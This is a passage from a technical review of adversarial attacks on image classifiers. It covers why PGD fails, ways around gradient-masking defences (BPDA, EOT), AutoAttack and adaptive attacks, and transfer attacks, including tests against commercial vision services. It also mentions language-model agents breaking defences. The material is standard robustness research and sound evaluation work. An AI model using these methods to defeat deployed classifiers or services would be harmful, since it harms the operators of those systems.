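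Saturation can also occur in classifiers trained without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. A linear classifier with 2,001 parameters never produced a zero gradient, while ResNet-20, with 568,033 parameters, produced one at the first step on all 1,000 images. A small convolutional network produced zero gradients on all 500 marked bubbles and on none of the empty ones. This fits the arithmetic above, because the network gave the wrong class a probability of 0.0 on the marked bubbles, but an average of about $10^{-21}$ on the empty ones, which a 32-bit number can still hold.

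Running only PGD would have made the more complex classifier look more robust. Model size did not cause PGD's failure, since Mahmood and colleagues report it for their three convolutional networks but not for their two vision transformers, which have about a hundred times as many parameters as ResNet-20. They overcame the problem with a modified DLR loss, because the standard version uses the third-largest logit and a two-class network has only two.

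### Curvature

FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image for the whole length of its step. Suppose the true class leads by a margin that depends on the share $t$ of the budget spent in the gradient's direction:

$$m(t) = 1 - 5t + 5t^2$$

The margin starts at 1 with a slope of −5, so a linear extrapolation to the full budget predicts a margin of −4, an easy success for the attack. But the margin curves back up to 1 at $t = 1$, so FGSM finds no adversarial example. Halfway there, the margin is −0.25 and the classifier is wrong. PGD with steps of a tenth of the budget would find a mistake at its third step.

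A shorter single step would have worked in this example. On real images, the best direction can also change along the way, and then a single step in the original direction may fail whatever its length. Carlini and Wagner's experiments suggest that this happens often. They tested FGSM with every step length, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class, and tested an iterative version, a forerunner of PGD, on the same task.

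| Dataset | FGSM success | Iterative success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 100% |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 2% | 99% |

Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that earlier attacks do worse on harder tasks "due to the complexity of the model", and the FGSM column fits this. The iterative column shows that taking more steps almost removes the problem. Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which limits the largest change to any pixel value, never failed, and it needed an average change of 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. These networks differ in image size and training data as well as complexity, so the falling numbers don't prove that complex networks are easier to fool, but they make it hard to attribute FGSM's 2% success rate to a robust network.

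### Gradient masking

Some networks have a component that makes the gradient useless for an attack, whatever the loss function or number of steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identify three causes of this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and give a way around each.

The simplest case is a defence with a non-differentiable part, such as one that rounds pixel values to a few levels before passing them to the network. As a pixel value rises, the rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues' backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real defence to compute the network's output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the defence changes the image only slightly, the approximation can be the unchanged image. Each gradient is slightly wrong,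 so the attack may need more steps, but the errors largely average out.

A recent example is a defence that compresses and decompresses each image before classification. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a network behind one such compressor kept 78.84% accuracy under ordinary white-box PGD, but only 0.98% under BPDA with a neural network in place of the compressor.

An attack can fail when the defence shifts or resizes every image at random, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). When Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, the accuracy of one randomised CIFAR-10 defence fell to 18.2%, from the 40.8% its developers had reported.

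Very deep computation can make a gradient-based attack fail because backpropagation multiplies the effects of successive layers. If each of 200 layers shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than a billionth of it is left at the end. If each enlarges it by a tenth, it grows by a factor of nearly 200 million. Defences that clean an image with a long optimisation loop can cause the same problem. Athalye and colleagues write the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker can then search over $z$ and compute the gradient without going through the loop.

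"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested its attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their gradients worked properly.

Masking often shows in the attack results. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, so a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. In *Keep It Real*, however, black-box PGD reduced the compressed network's accuracy to 48.76%, while white-box PGD had almost no effect. An attack with many steps should also do at least as well as one with a single step, and a larger budget should never raise accuracy. With an unlimited budget the attacker can turn any photograph into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. Mahmood and colleagues'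 convolutional networks failed this last check. Athalye and colleagues also recommend trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. This search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed.

These signs don't catch every case, and a defender can mask gradients unintentionally. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work in which TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

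### Poor settings

PGD can fail even with a good gradient if it stops too early. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.5/255, ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so the attack never reaches the edge of the budget. If the steps are too long, the attack bounces between opposite edges. More iterations won't necessarily fix a bad step size, because the loss tends to level off after a few iterations.

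Croce and Hein developed Auto-PGD (APGD) to avoid hand-tuning. Its step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the attack has stopped finding better points. Across 43 networks, switching from the best fixed-step version of PGD to APGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, and from 50.47% to 48.53% with the DLR loss. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the choice of step size, at least on average.

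A common check is to run the attack for more steps and see whether robust accuracy changes. In *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, increasing the PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%. The paper takes this as evidence that the network does not mask its gradients. It is good evidence that 40 steps were enough for that loss. But an attack whose gradient is exactly zero would also give the same result at 40 and 1,000 steps, so the check has to be combined with a different loss and an attack that uses no gradient.

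### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines such checks, and counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds.

- APGD with cross-entropy adapts the step size, and so guards against a badly chosen one.
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss aims in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes. It guards against saturation, and against pursuing a wrong class that is hard to reach when another is close.
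- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits, and works on some networks that mask the gradient of the loss.
- Square makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs only the network's scores, so a broken gradient can't mislead it.

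Croce and Hein ran the package on dozens of published defences. The table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks. One is from Mądry and colleagues, and the other three are from defences that the groups of Pang, Chan and Xiao published in 2020.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
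| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other. On each of the other three networks, at least one attack failed badly, though not always the same one. Targeted DLR was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any network, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 non-random networks were less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points.

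### Attacks fitted to one defence

In Xiao's row, an attack with no access to the gradient beats all three that use it, which is one of the warning signs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explained why in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defence, called k-winners-take-all, replaces the usual activation function. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version they attacked, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the network's scores jump.

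The defence's developers claimed 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They had tested it using gradient attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and using adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss fluctuated sharply, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They plotted the loss near an image and found plateaus separated by sudden drops and rises, even when the image changed by less than 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the next one.

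To smooth the surface, they estimated the average slope around the current image at each of 100 steps, using 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. The attack was crude and computationally heavy, at two million perturbations per image, but it reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack had left accuracy at 18.5% on a network with the same defence, under almost the same budget. The defence had also made adversarial training worse, probably because the attack used in training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples for the network to learn from.

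Tramèr and colleagues also broke twelve other published defences. The developers of nearly all thirteen had tested them against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, but had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier one. No single method would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language-model agents to break defences. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These figures are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what an agent could do now, because agents have become much better at programming since then.

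Showing that a network is robust is harder than showing that it is vulnerable. One adversarial example is enough to prove vulnerability, but an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is inadequate. A poor result from a default attack should therefore be attributed to the attack until stronger ones, including some designed for that network, have also failed.

### Testing large networks

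Strong tests take a lot of computation, so researchers scale them back on large networks. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But for lack of computing power, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack's steps from 100 to 40 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. It also left out FAB, which it judged too weak to threaten the networks it was testing. It estimates that the resulting error favours the network by about half a point. An error of that size doesn't matter when comparing networks with very different scores, but it could decide a close ranking.

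Better single attacks may make such cuts unnecessary. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logit difference with a difference in probabilities, $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ belongs to the most likely wrong class. On most of 29 leading networks, this attack came within about 0.2 points of AutoAttack in 3% of the running time. Combined with a second attack, it was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 and took a quarter of the time. *SDM* (2026) also reports a white-box attack with higher success rates than earlier ones for a similar amount of computation.

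However, all 29 networks had adversarial training. Like cross-entropy, a loss computed from probabilities flattens out when the network is almost certain, so this attack may be a poor choice for an ordinary classifier with very large logits.

Xie and colleagues' results also provide a direct test of whether PGD becomes less effective as networks grow. They include four sizes of ConvNeXt, from roughly 29 to 198 million parameters, attacked on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. If size made PGD miss more adversarial examples, the difference between PGD and AutoAttack would be larger for the larger models.

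| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 51.20% | 47.60% | 3.60 points |
| ConvNeXt-S | 52.69% | 49.65% | 3.04 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.10% | 53.84% | 2.26 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 57.87% | 55.86% | 2.01 points |

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack narrows instead. The largest difference among the eleven ImageNet networks, 9.2 points, is for a defence called Mixing, so a classifier's design seems to matter more than its size. A vision transformer in the NatADiff results also shows a gap between the two attacks. For large classifiers with ordinary training, the ballot experiment is the more relevant warning. If PGD fails on one of them, the easiest next step is to look at the logit gaps and run the attack again with a loss on logit differences.

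## Why do attacks made on one network miss another?

The remedies for a failing attack all require some access to the target network, at least to its outputs. An attacker without any access can run a standard attack on a surrogate network and hope that the target makes the same mistake. If $f_s$ is the surrogate and $f_t$ is the target, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_s(x+\delta), y)$$

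and succeeds if $f_t(x+\delta^*) \neq y$. The target does not appear in the first formula, so the attacker can find the best possible change for the surrogate and still fail.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model gives an idea of how similar the two networks have to be. Suppose both are linear, all their weights have the same size $m$, and the weights have the same sign for a share $q$ of the $n$ inputs. The attacker takes the signs from the surrogate. Where the signs agree, the change lowers the target's score, and everywhere else it raises it. The target's score therefore falls by

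$$\varepsilon m n\,(2q - 1)$$

In the earlier example of a photograph attacked with a budget of 8/255, $\varepsilon m n$ was 4.7. If the networks agree on 60% of the inputs, the target's score falls by only 0.9. A score of 3 falls below zero only if they agree on more than about 82% of the inputs, or about 66% if the attacker doubles the budget. At 50% agreement, the attack does no better than random noise.

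### Overfitting to the surrogate

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between ImageNet networks in 2016. They attacked 1,000 photographs on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255, then tested the altered images on other networks, including a second Inception v3 trained from a different random start and the newer Inception v4. They compared FGSM with two iterative attacks. The basic iterative method takes 20 small steps away from the true class, and the iterative least-likely-class method takes 20 small steps towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability.

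| Target | Measure | FGSM | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Inception v3 | Transfer rate | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Inception v4 | Transfer rate | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| Second Inception v3 | Error on all attacked images | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Inception v4 | Error on all attacked images | 45% | 42% | 27% |

Adversarial examples made with the least-likely-class method fooled the network they were made on more than 99% of the time, but only 9% also fooled Inception v4. Most of this drop occurred even when the design stayed the same, since only 13% fooled a network with the same design but different weights.

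Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, though they did not test this. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned quirks of its training data, but here it means that the attack has fitted its pattern to quirks of the surrogate's weights. FGSM uses only one gradient, which reflects broad tendencies that similar networks may share. Each further step in an iterative attack fits the pattern more closely to details of the surrogate's loss that differ in other networks.

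But the transfer rates make FGSM's advantage look larger than it is. They count only photographs that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. FGSM often fails on its own network, so the photographs left in its count are probably the ones that are easy to attack, while nearly all photographs remain in the count for the least-likely-class method. When the researchers counted every attacked photograph, FGSM and the basic iterative method did almost equally well. The least-likely-class method still did badly. The second Inception v3 misclassified 32% of the photographs attacked this way, compared with about 22% of clean ones.

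Aiming for a particular wrong class probably explains part of that weakness. An attack that only has to move an image away from "goldfinch" can succeed by reaching any other class, while one that targets a single, very dissimilar class relies on how the surrogate happens to represent that class.

A recent comparison confirms that extra steps can reduce transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and with a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 54.6%. Ten steps of the basic iterative method raised success on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%.

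### Does the gap widen with complexity?

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of whether it resists transferred attacks. In the same comparison, an iterative attack with momentum, described below, succeeded on 57.9% of images against VGG-16 and 53.4% against MobileNet-v2. The success rates differed by only 4.5 percentage points, although VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and MobileNet-v2 has 3.5 million.

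The type of network had a larger effect. On average, the attack succeeded on about 50% of images against three convolutional networks, but on 23% against four transformers. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first, while a vision transformer lets every patch of the image influence every other one. Gradients that depend on how one design combines pixels may not help much against the other. The transformers are also more accurate than VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 on clean photographs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of design from the effect of accuracy.

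A mismatch between designs doesn't seem to hurt transfer in both directions. Wang and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, ViT, with a method called token gradient regularization, which damps extreme gradients inside the transformer. The resulting examples fooled four convolutional networks and three other transformers at the same average rate, 69%. This attack is more advanced than the one on ResNet-50, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Even so, they suggest that convolutional networks and transformers share many weaknesses, and that a simple attack on ResNet-50 fails to find them.

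### Small pockets of error

Adversarial examples might also transfer badly because they lie in small regions where one network is wrong and others are right. If a more complex network has a more intricate boundary between classes, it could have more of these regions, and they would be less likely to overlap with another network's.

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures how stable a network's answer is around a given image by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of it. The image's persistence is the largest noise level up to which the network still assigns at least 70% of the copies to the original class. The table gives the average persistence of clean and adversarial images for some of the paper's networks. Only the ratios of clean to adversarial persistence, not the noise levels themselves, are comparable between MNIST and ImageNet.

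| Network | Clean images | Adversarial images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 0.93 | 1.68 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 channels | 0.35 | 0.027 | 13 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.793 | 0.0929 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 | 13 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples tend to be less stable than clean images on more complex networks. Fooling the simplest network takes such large changes that the altered images are more stable than the clean ones. But the pattern depends on the kind of complexity. The persistence of adversarial examples falls sharply with added layers and a switch to convolutions, but it more than triples as the convolutional network widens from 4 to 512 channels. The ImageNet comparison covers only two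 networks and photographs of a single class, the goldfinch.

An attack that stops just past the boundary also produces an unstable example, whatever the shape of the region. The researchers examined the shape by moving in a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG-16 classifies as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped suddenly at the boundary between the two classes. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about equally low just before and just after the crossing. The sudden drop suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial example.

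Seen from the clean image, such regions can be almost impossible to find by chance. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image with $n$ values at a distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary. (Distance here is the ordinary straight-line length, not the largest change to one pixel value.) They add random noise, drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the image, and prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

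$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the noise can be up to five times as long as the shortest successful attack, the probability is at most about $3 \times 10^{-28}$. As in the linear example, random noise is far weaker than an attack that follows the gradient.

Real networks show the same contrast, though less extremely. A single-gradient attack could fool ResNet-50 on 94.2% of the ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each of these photographs, Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack they found. The network misclassified only 2.5% of the photographs even once. On typical two-class problems from CIFAR-10, however, random noise of that strength caused at least one misclassification for about 41% of the vulnerable images.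 The formula gives each attempt at most a one in ten million chance of success, so the decision boundaries in those problems must be curved, or closer to the images than the attack indicated.

Sutton and colleagues also infer from their theory that adding random noise to an attacked image is very unlikely to restore the right answer. This is compatible with the persistence results, in which a little noise was enough to change the network's answer, because an image can leave the wrong class without returning to the right one. When Bell and colleagues added more and more noise to the altered goldfinch, "indigo bunting" soon lost its lead. "Goldfinch" regained the lead only for a narrow range of noise levels before other classes took over, and for some images the original class never regained it. With only two classes and a flat boundary, the formula above also implies that noise can carry an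 attacked image back at most half the time, however strong the noise is.

The two studies also measure different things. One finds that only a tiny share of the surroundings of a clean image is adversarial, while the other finds that the predicted class changes a short distance from an adversarial example. Both findings can hold if the adversarial region is close to the clean image and curves away sharply on all sides.

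Only the persistence results do much to explain weak transfer. Two networks with the same flat boundary would share all their adversarial examples, even though random noise would almost never produce one. But if an example lies in a small, curved pocket, a slight difference in another network's boundary can leave it outside the pocket. Neither study tested this by running its adversarial examples on a second network.

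Attacks that search for wide regions of high loss have transferred better, which indirectly supports the idea that adversarial examples fail to transfer because they sit in narrow pockets. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) adds the small extra change that would most reduce the surrogate's loss, then adjusts the adversarial example to keep the loss high despite that change. An example that survives this has high loss all around it. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, RAP raised the success rate against ViT from the momentum attack's 14.5% to 23.8%. Maximin expected flatness, a newer attack that also looks for wide regions, reached 68.4%. These attacks also compute gradients at neighbouring points, which could help by smoothing out the surrogate's peculiarities, so the gain doesn't prove that narrow pockets were the problem.

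### Making attacks transfer better

In the linear example, an attack transfers better if it raises $q$, the share of inputs on which the surrogate's gradient also points in the right direction for the target. Most methods for improving transfer try to average out what is specific to the surrogate.

**Momentum** keeps a running total of past gradients instead of using only the latest one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}$$

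The attack then steps along the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep, and the division stops one large gradient from dominating. The total builds up in directions that recur at every step, while directions that keep reversing cancel out. Momentum raised the basic iterative method's success rate against VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

**Random input transformations** alter the image before each gradient computation. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image at random and pads it back to its original size. This steers the attack away from patterns that work only at exact pixel positions and towards ones that still work after small shifts. Adding DIM to momentum raised the attack's success rate against Inception v3 from 37.4% to 57.1%.

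**Reweighted skip-connection gradients** make an attack rely less on the computations most specific to the surrogate. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block adds a correction to its input, $z_{i+1} = z_i + h_i(z_i)$, so the gradient through the block has two parts, one through the skip connection and one through the correction $h_i$. The skip gradient method (SGM) multiplies the second part by a factor below 1. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, so a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient that passes through all 16 corrections to about 0.0015% of its usual size, while the gradient that passes only through skip connections keeps its full weight. SGM raised success against MobileNet-v2 from 53.4% to 75.7%.

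**Ensemble attacks** target several surrogates at once, usually by averaging their outputs or losses. A change that fools four different networks is more likely to fool a fifth. Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 to a ResNet-50 surrogate raised the success rate against Swin, a transformer, from 28.1% to 65.3%.

The table compares these methods on four targets. The methods in the last four rows all build on the attack with momentum. The ensemble has no results for the two networks it used as surrogates.

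| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum and SGM | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| Momentum and DIM | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Momentum and four surrogates | – | – | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| Momentum and OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

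OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines many transformations with random perturbations and accumulates the gradients. It uses the same surrogate, budget and number of steps as the basic iterative method, though each step takes more computation. It succeeded against ViT twelve times as often as the basic method. Many changes within the same budget fooled both the surrogate and ViT, so the basic method transferred poorly mostly because it didn't find them.

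Causing a particular error is still much harder. When the attacker had to make ViT choose a specified class, OPS's success rate fell to 13.0%. Another attack made ResNet-50 choose the target class every time, but ViT only 0.9% of the time.

Progress has also been uneven, despite the many published methods. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones they were expected to beat, and they blame unfair comparisons in earlier work. For example, an attack that adjusts its step size and momentum had an average success rate of 39.9% across all the networks, while an older method that corrects each gradient using nearby points averaged 52.7%. A poor transfer result may therefore reflect an outdated attack.

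### Tests on commercial services

Laboratory tests also make transfer easier than it may be in practice, because the surrogate and target networks have usually learned the same classes from the same photographs. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that popular evaluations make an assumption that violates the black-box setting, and proposes tests in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the target.

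Commercial image-recognition services come closer to that condition, since their customers know neither the network nor its training data. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four of these services with 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They used nine algorithms to make adversarial examples on small surrogates they had trained in many different ways. An attack counted as a success if the service no longer gave a suitable label with at least 50% confidence for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Baidu and Aliyun.

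They also tried a crude alternative that randomly moved every pixel value up or down by a tenth of the full range, repeating this until the surrogate made a mistake or 1,000 attempts had failed.

| Service | Average over the attacks on ResNets | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

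The random changes did better than the average attack on every service, although they used no gradients. The comparison is not equal, because the random changes are about three times as large as a budget of 8/255 allows, and some of the gradient attacks were designed to make the smallest possible change. But the result shows that a service's confidence in the right label can fall simply because the picture is noisier. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much of a transfer attack's success comes from the surrogate's gradient.

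Mao and colleagues found that transfer success depended strongly on the overall length of the perturbation, with a correlation above 0.8, and much less on the largest change to any one value. In their tests, as in 2016, single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. This may be partly because single-step attacks make larger changes overall, in addition to overfitting less. FGSM, a single-step attack, changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget. In an iterative attack with steps of 1, a value that goes up 13 times and down 7 times ends only 6 from where it started.

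Neither the surrogate's complexity nor the target service's had a simple effect on how well attacks transferred. Services that were more accurate on clean photographs were not consistently more robust. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked about equally well as surrogates for the object-recognition services. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version raised misclassification by 7.8 points over the 11-layer one, but the 13- and 19-layer versions brought no improvement. Pretraining improved the surrogates' accuracy by about 5% but slightly weakened attacks that aimed for any wrong label.

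Stronger transfer attacks have had much higher success rates. *StyLess* (2023) used ResNet-50 to attack Google Cloud Vision with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An existing attack changed the service's top label for 75.6% of them, and the new method raised this to 85.2%. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested whether an attack could make a chosen class appear among Google's ten labels. Its new attack, RAP, succeeded on 342 of 500 photographs, compared with 232 for the baseline.

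These rates are not comparable with the 23.2% in the table because the attacks and the definitions of success differ. Counting any change in the top label as a success can be lenient. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", all with high confidence, and swapping the first two would change the top label without causing a real mistake. Making a chosen class appear is more convincing, since random damage to the picture is unlikely to produce that class. The tests are several years old, so they are weak evidence about the services' current networks.

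### What a failed transfer means

A failed transfer is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack. Attacks made on ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method succeeded against ViT on 7.5% of images, so ViT would have looked robust if tested with that method alone. OPS, using the same surrogate and budget, succeeded on 90.6%.

Transfer attacks can make even a strong defence look stronger than it is. In the RobustBlack comparison, LGV rarely transferred to the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but AutoAttack often fooled it. The low transfer rate indicates how well the network would resist an outsider using that attack and surrogate. It doesn't estimate how many adversarial examples exist, and the protection may disappear if the weights leak or someone finds a better transfer method.

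Weak transfer is therefore only a limited argument against standard attacks. It shows that simple gradient attacks made on one surrogate often miss a different network, but not that the second network is robust or that its size protects it. Collins and colleagues' finding that diffusion-made examples transfer better is stronger evidence for natural adversarial examples if the comparison is with attacks designed to transfer than if it is with plain PGD.

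## Does it matter whether an adversarial example lies on the data manifold?

One argument for natural adversarial examples is that standard attacks push images off the data manifold, so the resulting errors reveal little about how a classifier handles real photographs. This argument claims both that the attacks leave the manifold and that the classifier is much more reliable on it.

Even if both claims are true, errors off the manifold still matter wherever an attacker controls the pixels, because the attacker can upload an altered image that no camera could have taken. The argument is stronger for systems that receive only ordinary photographs.

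### A plane in three dimensions

Suppose that each input has three values and that all real data lie on the plane $x_3 = 0$. A classifier computes the score

$$s = x_1 + 10\,x_3$$

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Take a cat at the point (1, 0, 0), which has a score of 1. An attacker who has to stay on the plane must bring $x_1$ down to zero, a distance of 1. An attacker who may leave the plane can also use $x_3$, which affects the score ten times as strongly. For a linear classifier, the shortest distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

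$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.0995$$

This path ends at about (0.99, 0, −0.099). Nearly all the movement is perpendicular to the plane, and $x_1$, the only value that distinguishes real cats from real dogs, has hardly changed.

If the weight on $x_3$ is $w$ instead of 10, the distance becomes $1/\sqrt{1+w^2}$.

| Weight on $x_3$ | Distance within the plane | Distance if the attacker may leave it |
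|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

All five classifiers give the same answers on real data, so the fragile one and the robust one have the same accuracy on any test set drawn from the plane.

Ordinary training leaves $w$ at its random starting value, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is proportional to $x_3$, which is zero in every training example. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove a similar result for small neural networks in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They show that moving along a single direction perpendicular to the data can flip the network's answer for any data point, although some points need a longer step than others. The starting weights are individually small, but their effects add up over many unused directions. In CIFAR-10,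 for example, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variation between images, leaving only 5% for the other 2,856.

Simple ways to shrink these weights include starting training with smaller values and using L2 regularisation, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If that number is 0.999, $w$ falls from 10 to 0.1 in about 4,600 steps, while training on the data keeps the useful weight on $x_1$ from disappearing. When Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights increased the size of the changes that unrestricted PGD attacks needed, but had almost no effect on attacks confined to the data's own 32 dimensions.

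The proof is far from covering practical networks. It requires many more unused dimensions than hidden neurons, and at the size of CIFAR-10 its condition would allow fewer than ten neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique. They also leave open what happens when the data lie on a curved surface, as images presumably do.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

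To test the argument on images, researchers have to know where the manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with a known manifold for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Their FONTS images show the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Each image is completely determined by its letter, its typeface and a few transformation settings, and this compact description is called its latent code.

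Stutz and colleagues attacked images with PGD, then searched for the image on the manifold nearest to each attacked image. It was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as in the plane example.

They then attacked the latent code instead of the pixels, so the result was always a valid letter, perhaps slightly more tilted or stretched. Successful attacks of this kind also exist, but they were much harder to find. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, their success rate fell closely in line with the ordinary test error, while the success rate of PGD on pixels barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, like the mistakes a classifier makes on a test set. More data on the plane improves the boundary within the plane but does not change $w$.

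Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, explored this idea with nearly unlimited data. Each of their SineNet images shows a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code of 1,200 numbers determines the curve, and a program computes the right answer, so the researchers could recheck the true label after every attack. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images, using each only once.

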